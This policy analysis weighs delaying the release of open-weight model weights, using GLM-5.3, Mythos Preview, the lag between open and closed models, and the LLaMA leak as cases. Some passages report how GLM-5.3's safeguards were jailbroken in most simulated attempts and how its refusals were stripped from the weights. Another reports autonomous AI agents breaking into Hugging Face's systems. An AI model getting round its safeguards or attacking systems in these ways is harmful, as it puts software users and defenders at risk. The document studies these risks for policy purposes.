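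*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Mythos Preview in isolated test environments. Kumari (2026) describes the design in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The first test, ExploitBench, uses flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic counted only complete attacks, so Z.ai's much higher ExploitBench score of 54.4 evidently measures something else, perhaps partial progress.

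The second test, an internal benchmark, requires a model to take full control of how a program runs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 percent. GLM-5.2 and two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed every time. Four successes are few, but this result is the best evidence that the release added a danger that other downloadable models did not already pose.

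Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session, it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a computer when its user visited a malicious page. In another test, the Flash model received public information about two known flaws, including a recent one in Chrome, and chained them into an attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of model time, which would cost $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices. Experts supervised these sessions, so the results don't show what a novice could do.

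GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass, and its refusals were easy to remove from the weights. Simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's altered copy of GLM-5.3 refused only 6 percent of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work. Other people were also altering the model within days. By 2 September they had uploaded several compressed versions, and one set had 74,544 downloads, though compression alone doesn't remove refusals.

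Fasano and colleagues conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but that defenders can benefit from the same capabilities. Anthropic has a stake in this result, which is a reason to check it. Anyone with the hardware can download GLM-5.3's open weights and repeat the tests, whereas only users approved by Anthropic can test Mythos Preview.

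Irregular's results a month later broadly point in the same direction. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, moving through several machines and repairing its own scripts when they failed. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. By that measure the newest closed models were well ahead again, although the two assessments did not use identical scenarios.

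### Z.ai's case for publishing

Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos. Baptista and Chen report that it argued advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not controlled by a few companies with closed models. The argument has some force, because volunteers maintain a lot of the software on which larger companies depend and may never be invited to a restricted programme. A security team that has the weights can also examine confidential code without sending it to anyone.

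However, Z.ai could have offered much of this without publishing the weights. Open-source maintainers can use an API, which Z.ai could have made free for them. Publication adds independence from Z.ai, which matters to users outside China who would not send the company their code or who fear losing access. But not everyone can use that independence, because according to KIberblick, running GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than a volunteer's computer has.

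Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which is also a competitor of Z.ai, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are close to the best available. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, GLM-5.3 lent credibility to both sides of the debate, because Z.ai took the danger seriously enough to wait but still decided to publish the model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request from The Straits Times for comment on Irregular's findings.

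### Would a longer closed period have changed the decision?

The two weeks ended before either of the first two outside assessments appeared.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after launch | Days after the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 on its own services | 0 | |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights | 14 | 0 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment | 34 | 20 |
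| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its assessment | 46 | 32 |

If both assessments had still appeared on the same dates, a closed period of five weeks would have covered CAISI's, and seven weeks would have covered Anthropic's. But a longer delay by Z.ai might have pushed the assessments back too. CAISI completed its report on GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out. For GLM-5.3, it took 20 days. The similar intervals suggest that CAISI did most of its work once it had the weights. A US government agency also has good reason not to send private test questions to a Chinese company's servers.

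The same goes for the most informative of Anthropic's tests, because outsiders can't alter a model's weights while the developer keeps them. To get the results in time, Z.ai would have had to run this test itself or lend the weights to someone it trusted, at the risk of a leak. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss showed that neither requires many weeks.

Even if Z.ai had received both assessments before 28 August, the main finding, that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking, would not have surprised the company, which had given this as its reason for the delay. Z.ai would have learned how easily the safeguards failed. It could then have spent more time countering the techniques that worked against the unaltered model, but it could have done little about people removing the refusals from their own copies.

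Z.ai had also promised on the first day that the weights would be available "in two weeks". It had helped write a risk management framework for open-weight models, but it did not say what result would make it keep GLM-5.3 closed. Z.ai justifies publication by the benefit to defenders, so a high hacking score does not count against publication in the way it would for a company that had promised to release only harmless models. A longer wait would therefore probably have given Z.ai better information without changing its decision. For the wait to change the decision, Z.ai would have needed to decide beforehand what level of danger would stop publication.

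### Attacks and repairs since August

The assessments by Anthropic and Irregular describe simulations and supervised research. At the end of October, Help Net Security and The Straits Times reported Irregular's findings without mentioning any real attack using GLM-5.3. This is mildly reassuring, but two months is a short time, and Z.ai has no logs from private copies. Investigators who find malicious code usually can't tell which model wrote it.

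There is also little evidence of defensive use beyond Z.ai's own search. If the affected projects repair the 2,436 flaws in its ledger, the benefit would be considerable. But Z.ai and its partners found those flaws before anyone could download the model, so the discoveries are evidence that GLM-5.3 is useful to defenders, not that defenders needed the weights.

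## Does a delay give defenders useful time if rivals publish similar models?

A closed period is also meant to give defenders time to prepare while only the developer holds the weights. They can, for instance, repair the software flaws the model can find before anyone else is able to run it. This can work even if the developer has already decided to publish, so it doesn't matter here whether Z.ai or Mistral would have changed their plans. The benefit depends on how quickly defenders can use the time and whether another company publishes a similar model before the period ends.

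### From a flaw to an installed patch

Suppose a model finds a possible flaw in the code of a widely used program. Somebody has to reproduce the flaw to confirm it is real, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists, and report it privately to the program's maintainers. The maintainers then design, test and release a patch. Until users install it, attackers can still exploit the flaw against them. Releasing the patch can even help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was.

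Security researchers therefore usually keep the details of a flaw secret for a while. By convention, they disclose it 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the maintainers finish one sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026).

AI has made finding flaws much faster than fixing them. Anthropic reports that a serious flaw found by Claude Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly. Many of them are volunteers, who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Models can write patches too, but a maintainer still has to check that they don't break something else.

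A two-week closed period like GLM-5.3's thus gives maintainers about enough time to patch a typical flaw reported on the first day, but leaves users no time to install the patch. Attackers could also get access at the same time as defenders, because any paying customer could use the model. To give defenders a real lead, a developer has to grant them access first and withhold it from most other people for much longer, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026.

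### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building complete attacks as one of the main reasons. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations have access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

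In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations, some of them in power, water and healthcare. That brought the total to roughly 200, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools.

Within about a month, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Mozilla, which tested the model on its Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version, over ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But the May update does not include the number of these high or critical flaws that the partners had fixed.

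Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the public figures for these are more complete. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026) gives the totals for May. Anthropic (2026) publishes later totals on a dashboard that also counts flaws found by its other models.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
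|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a check | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Between the two dates they patched about three a day, and at that pace the other 4,458 would take nearly four years. The projection is crude because some reports are wrong, maintainers won't consider every real flaw worth fixing, and Anthropic may miss unannounced patches. On the other hand, the count includes patches that users may not have installed.

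Outside readers have found problems in these records. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined them in late summer for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way.

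Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90 percent of the checked findings were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry also becomes "withdrawn" when someone edits its details and it gets a new identifier. The gap in the severity ratings is harder to explain away, and it means the number of serious flaws is probably well below Anthropic's first estimates.

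In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports the British institute AISI's own tests, describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. However, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, people outside Glasswing could get similar capabilities from OpenAI that spring, though only under OpenAI's safeguards and logging.

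### An open-weight rival in less than five months

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, on 28 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which built complete browser attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 143 days earlier.

The dashboard's count of 421 patches comes from an update two days before the weights came out. Garrity counted another 2,096 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. So the head start allowed a few hundred repairs in open-source software, plus an unknown and perhaps much larger number in the partners' own products, but left thousands of known flaws open. Publishing Mythos Preview in April would still have been much worse, because 99 percent of the serious flaws it had found were unfixed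 then, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

More time would have helped, but so would more people to fix the flaws. Companies that used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to check their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster patching largely to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and careful private disclosure. A developer planning a closed period could therefore do more for open-source projects by paying for engineers than by extending the period a few weeks.

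### Does the argument work for biology?

Software suits this argument unusually well because defenders can use the model to find the same flaws as attackers and then fix them. In biology, defenders usually can't fix the weakness in advance, because they don't know which pathogen somebody might make and can't update people's immune systems the way they update software.

Biological defences are also slow. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and many people in poorer countries waited much longer for a dose. Better ventilation, stockpiles of masks and networks that detect outbreaks early take years to build. Some measures are quicker. For example, companies that make DNA to order could tighten their checks on customers within weeks, but they don't need early access to a particular model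 to do that.

A closed period of a few months therefore does little to prepare society for a model that gives real help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices such help. If an open-weight developer cannot rule it out either, defenders' need for time is a reason to wait for years, or not to publish at all.

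### What one delay adds when others publish

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios noted that Chinese open-weight models were closing in on American ones and could reach the public sooner. This leads to a common objection that a delay by a single developer protects nobody if a rival publishes a similar model a week later, because attackers will use that one instead.

Suppose a developer could publish a model today but waits d days, and someone else will publish a comparable model g days from now. The delay keeps that level of capability from the public for d or g days, whichever is shorter. A 90-day delay provides only 60 days if a rival needs 60 days to catch up, and none if the rival has already published.

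This reasoning relies on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the concept into a six-step framework that compares an open model with closed models and with older technology such as web search. The last column below applies the steps to GLM-5.3, which came out two years after the framework.

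| Step | What the assessor has to establish | Attacks on browsers with GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Criminals of moderate skill build attacks that work through malicious web pages |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Expert groups already build such attacks, and closed models can help people who get past their safeguards |
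| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Automatic browser updates and company security teams |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What the open model adds, given steps 2 and 3 | It succeeded at a few difficult tasks on which other open models always failed |
| 5. Ease of defending against the new risk | Whether defences can adapt | Quickly for browsers, slowly for equipment that people rarely update |
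| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Experts supervised some of the tests, and nobody knows how many attackers can run the model |

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They thought this risk was low for the automated detection of software flaws, because people had long had other tools for it. That was reasonable for models like Llama 2, but newer models can build complete attacks. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that the risk would change as models and defences improved.

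A delay can improve the defences in steps 3 and 5 of the framework, so the same weights may add less risk in November than in August. The value of g comes from step 2, and a developer has to estimate it in advance.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) did this for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated computer networks. CAISI and Epoch AI have made similar comparisons.

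| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, on the later model | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
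| Barry, for Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Combined index of hacking tests | 6–7 months |

The estimates of the lag differ mainly because they come from different tests. GLM-5.2 did relatively well on short tasks but stalled partway through the long attack, and AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has more of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

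In AISI's tests, the lag was 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and it has since shrunk. AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities, so a developer can't assume that open models are four to seven months behind in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an earlier estimate of the general lag, four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

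An open model can still enable harm when an equally skilled closed model is available, because the closed model comes with filters and logs and may cost more. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who wants to try hundreds of targets may prefer a cheaper model even if it fails more often.

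### Why Kimi K3 was not GLM-5.3

These averages can hide large differences between open-weight models released around the same time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, while the model was still closed, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, but an outside assessment can evidently appear within an eleven-day closed period.

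The main test was ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models, with their outer safeguards switched off, achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an overall score, which also counts partial progress, of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent.

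Kimi K3 was more capable in the simulated company network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also reports clear progress over GLM-5.2, but no verified success on the company's hardest tasks.

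In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took the Kimi K3 results as a sign that the alarm over open-weight models might exceed the threat. But the article also reports that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored equally on a general intelligence index, while GLM-5.3 scored far higher on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests. Z.ai could truthfully have said in August that an equally intelligent open model was already available, but defenders would have learned very little from that about the risk of browser attacks. A developer that cites a rival's model to justify publication therefore has to compare the two models on the dangerous skill itself.

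### When is it worth waiting anyway?

A delay matters most when the developer is ahead, because then g is large. For Anthropic in April, g was 143 days if we accept GLM-5.3 as comparable. Z.ai led only among open-weight developers, but its lead seems to have lasted longer than its delay. Help Net Security reported that at the end of October, GLM-5.3 still had the best result of any open-weight model Irregular had tested. Defenders therefore probably gained the full two weeks, though that was too short for much patching. Waiting gives defenders almost nothing when the developer is several months behind the best open-weight model in every dangerous skill.

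The objection about rivals also becomes misleading when every developer uses it. OpenAI's researchers warned in their work on gpt-oss that many small steps can add up to a dangerous model. In the summer of 2026, the best open-weight score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 percent with GLM-5.2 in June to 32.2 percent with Kimi K3 in July and 54.4 percent with GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot could call Kimi K3's 8-point gain small, but the best open-weight score rose 30 points in about ten weeks, which only a comparison with a fixed starting point would reveal.

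Developers could also lengthen the lag by waiting together. If all the companies that publish leading open-weight models waited three months, a lag of four to seven months would become seven to ten, close to the lag AISI measured in 2025. At the pace of open-source repairs since May, three months would allow about 290 more patches, a small part of the backlog. The extra time would be much more useful if somebody also paid for the repairs. The arrangement would be fragile without binding rules, because the first capable developer to publish would end the wait for everyone.

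## What does a closed period cost research, competition and users?

A closed period also keeps the weights from people who would put them to good use. They can usually still use the model through the developer's API, which is enough for writing code or answering questions, but some kinds of work need the weights. How much these people lose depends mainly on how long they wait. The table assumes that one developer delays one model while older open-weight models remain available.

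| What people can do with the weights | Two weeks' wait | Six months' wait | Permanent closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study how the model works inside | Projects start slightly later | Findings may come too late to improve the model | Only the developer and people it admits can do this |
| Repeat an experiment on the same model | Little harm | Early results may not apply to the published version | Nobody can repeat the work once the developer retires the model |
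| Run it privately or offline | Little harm, except in an emergency | Users make do with an older model | Users never get this model |
| Adapt it to a small language | Little harm, since collecting texts takes longer | The adapted model is a generation behind | It depends on what the developer allows |
| Avoid one supplier's prices and withdrawals | Brief dependence | Leaving the supplier becomes costly | Lasting dependence |

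These estimates are judgements because no available study measures what people lose when an open-weight model arrives late. The studies cover how people use these models, so we have to estimate the loss from a delay using the size of the benefit.

### Research on the models themselves

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model produces its answers. One of its main methods is to change something inside the model and see how the output changes, which outsiders can't do through an ordinary API. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a closed model can prove that something is possible, since one example is enough, but is useless for studying internal mechanisms. Studying those mechanisms sometimes requires the training data or code as well as the weights.

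*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings from papers at a leading machine learning conference, provides similar evidence. Findings based on direct observation or on changing a model came mostly from open models, while research on closed models relied largely on correlations. Language models extracted and checked the findings, so the catalogue probably contains some errors.

Researchers also need a model that stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of prime number recognition in which results varied by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI no longer offers either version of GPT-3.5, so nobody can rerun that part of the test. A hosted model may also come with hidden instructions and filters, which make it hard to tell whether the model or the software around it produced a result. Someone with the weights can keep a copy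 and run it without these additions.

A short delay would hardly affect most science. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) analysed about half a million papers and found that 78 percent of the models scientists adopted were open. Scientists customised open models in 40 percent of cases and closed models in 18 percent. But the models were typically three to six years old when the papers came out, and in 2024 nearly three quarters had fewer than a billion parameters. Many analysed images, whereas a developer worried about hacking or biological weapons would be delaying a very different kind of model.

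Research with language models is closer to the frontier, but it lags too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compares the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best ones available at the time. It reports a median gap of 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about 1.3 times the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was 3.52 points in papers that stated when they ran their tests, so the larger figure may partly reflect guesses about dates. Gringras and Salahshoor do not know why researchers chose older models. If the reason was poor access, long closed periods would make the lag worse.

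Permanent closure would do much more damage, because many researchers now use open-weight models as their main tool. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles. Of the papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of language models, 44 percent used an open-weight family.

### Private use and small languages

Hospitals and banks that must keep confidential data on their own machines may have to use an open-weight model even when a closed one performs better. In a test of nine models on cancer treatment decisions, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that the closed Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 15 percent higher than the open-weight GLM-5, though it cost about ten times as much ($20.68 for the whole test, compared with $2.07).

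Those were API prices. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that buying the processors needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model costs at least $200,000.

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for around three quarters of downloads. A developer could therefore hold back its largest model and still serve most people who download open models, as long as its smaller models weren't dangerous too. It would have to test them, since even the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash could chain browser flaws into an attack.

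*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models locally, found that members valued control, privacy and the freedom to experiment without paying for each request. They also complained that open models were harder to install and generally less capable than closed ones. The members are enthusiasts, so their reasons may not be typical.

The benefit for small languages is plausible but poorly documented. A university could train an open model further on texts in a language that no large company considers profitable. Kapoor and colleagues cite one such project but do not say how many people this work reaches or how much it improves the models. *Beyond the Binary* mentions that more people from Africa, Asia and Latin America are contributing to open AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but this is only indirect evidence. The paper also says that specific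 studies of the economic impact of advanced open-weight models are limited.

### Prices and suppliers

Once the weights are public, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to the model. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that this ties the price to the cost of renting the hardware. During a closed period, the developer can charge more, although customers can still switch to another model.

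Nagle and Yue (2025) tried to put a value on this competition in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, using data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. Closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens, though they cost roughly six times as much as open ones. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models that were cheaper and did better on benchmarks.

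That figure is an upper estimate of what customers could gain, because it leaves out the cost of switching and any qualities that benchmarks miss. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, suggests that people pay for closed models when the task is valuable and use open ones for large volumes of less valuable work.

Nagle and Yue's estimate of what open models already save their users is much smaller, between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, or about $13 million to $47 million every two weeks. Delaying one model for two weeks should cost its future users less than this, because they could keep using older open models. However, the data cover just under 1 percent of the market and leave out private use and fine-tuned models, which may be worth more than everything Nagle and Yue measured.

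A six-month delay would matter more now that open models catch up so quickly. According to Eastwood's summary of the study, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, open models usually match a new closed model within 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier. If every open-weight developer waited another six months, the lag would grow to about 39 weeks.

A model can put pressure on competitors even before its weights are available. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own service in July 2026, shares in Z.ai's parent company, Zhipu AI, fell 35.1 percent in two days. Taboga warns that other news moved markets on the same days, so the launch may not have caused the whole fall.

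Even a short closed period leaves customers dependent on one supplier, which may not be able to serve them all. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after the launch because demand exceeded its capacity. A government can also cut off a hosted model. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The main reason to keep a model closed is that it can be stopped if it is dangerous, but this also means that a business can lose a model it relies on through no fault of its own.

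### When safeguards shut out a defender

In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's security team had to work out what they had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried to analyze the attack with leading models through commercial APIs. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

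The team turned to GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had published a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. Using AI, the team finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Neither the attackers' data nor the passwords and keys mentioned in it left the company.

Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue told Forlini that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". The company's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in promoting this lesson. Still, its account is specific, and it adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

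The refusals came from the filters, which a provider could relax for security teams it had already checked. That would have solved part of the problem, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to another company during an attack. It would also have needed approval beforehand, since applying in the middle of an attack would be impractical.

A two-week delay of GLM-5.2 would have made no difference, because the weights would still have come out before the attack. After a six-month delay, the team would have had to try an older open model, and we don't know whether that would have been good enough. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also says open models can be useful for examining private code, but warns that users would be paying for hardware,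 engineers and checking the results instead of API access.

### Who decides when the wait is over?

During a closed period, the developer decides who gets the model first, what they can do with it and when everyone else can have it. Anthropic, for example, chose the partners in Project Glasswing, and a company it left out had to protect its software without Mythos Preview. Early users may gain a commercial advantage over competitors, who have no obvious way to appeal. Kapoor and colleagues object more generally that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, whereas people with the weights can choose differently.

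Critics also worry that a temporary closure will become permanent. A developer can always find another risk to investigate, and meanwhile it earns money from its API. By then, customers who adopted the preview because they expected the weights may have built too much around it to leave easily. OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed, which is only a partial precedent because it had not promised those weights. In the best-known cases of temporary closure, GPT-2, GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4, the companies did publish the weights.

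A fixed publication date would reassure customers but, as with Mistral and Z.ai, would commit the developer before it had seen the results. An outside body could decide instead, but it would need to be independent enough to refuse the developer's requests for more time as well as requests to publish.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, goes further and accuses the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit commercially if open models came out later. But that benefit can't fully explain closed periods, since Z.ai and Mistral introduced them for their own models.

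### Would an American delay favour Chinese developers?

Chinese companies already lead in open-weight models. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. By February 2026, 70 percent of new derivatives were based on a Chinese model. The download counts include automated downloads and miss copies downloaded from other sites, so they are only a rough guide to use.

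In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States would make the world less safe by abandoning open-weight models, because other countries would use Chinese models anyway and American developers would lose the chance to spread better safeguards through their own. He also thinks the two governments could agree on safety rules more easily if both had advanced open models to regulate.

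Hedlin argues against a ban or a withdrawal, and his reasons apply much less to a short delay. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, yet Lambert and Brand later found that the larger version had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads they would expect for a model of its size. In 2026, Moonshot held back weights for eleven days and Z.ai for two weeks, so a similar delay would not put an American company behind them.

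A six-month wait would be a real handicap if only American companies observed it. Many developers choosing a base for their products would probably pick the latest Chinese model over an American one that was half a year old. But American delays did not create China's present lead. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the downloads, partly because the company publishes many small versions.

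Chinese models' lead is also less complete in science than the download figures suggest. Dunivin estimates that 37.1 percent of single-family papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. Among papers with no visible link to China, 9.2 percent did and 18.5 percent used an open-weight model from elsewhere, so American and European developers still have users to lose.

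### What controlled access can replace

Supporters of closure reply that a developer can offer many of these benefits without publishing the weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models could be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first, and explored other ways of sharing them. The best known is structured access, which gives chosen users more access than ordinary customers get.

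A research programme could give vetted scientists free API access with fewer filters, which would be enough for most tests of what a model does. For similar reasons, Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay for API access. To make the experiments repeatable, the developer would also have to let researchers select an exact version and promise to keep it available. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that offered both with adequate assurances. They suggest that a provider could also host the model without the surrounding software, so that researchers know what they are testing.

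Interpretability research is harder to support during a closed period. The developer could run outside researchers' experiments on its own servers and send back measurements from inside the model, but it would need staff to help them and might worry that the measurements would reveal trade secrets. Researchers who found something embarrassing to the developer would also need its permission to continue.

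Hosted fine-tuning could help a group that wants to adapt the model to a language with few speakers. Kapoor and colleagues note that such services tend to be more restrictive and expensive than fine-tuning the weights directly, and that users can make only the changes the developer supports. The group would also have to give the developer its texts and would lose the adapted model if the service closed.

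An access programme can't let people run a model offline, let other hosts compete on price or keep the model available after the developer withdraws it. These benefits require a copy that the developer can't take back, and that loss of control also makes publication dangerous. A good programme can cover much of what researchers need during a closed period of a few weeks, but people who need independence from the developer have to wait for the weights or use another model.

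## Can a closed period be required and enforced?

OpenAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral each decided for themselves whether to hold back a model's weights and for how long. To make a closed period binding, a government would have to require developers to wait, prevent leaks in the meantime, and act against any developer that publishes early. Current law requires almost no waiting, and a leak can end a closed period even when everyone meant to observe it. The best-known leak involved Meta's model weights in 2023.

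### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case, for non-commercial research only. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share it with others, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

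Meta sent copyright complaints to GitHub and Hugging Face about copies of the weights and links to them on those sites, but people were already building on the model. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that could run the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the same model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuning cost less than $600, and anyone with the leaked weights could repeat it.

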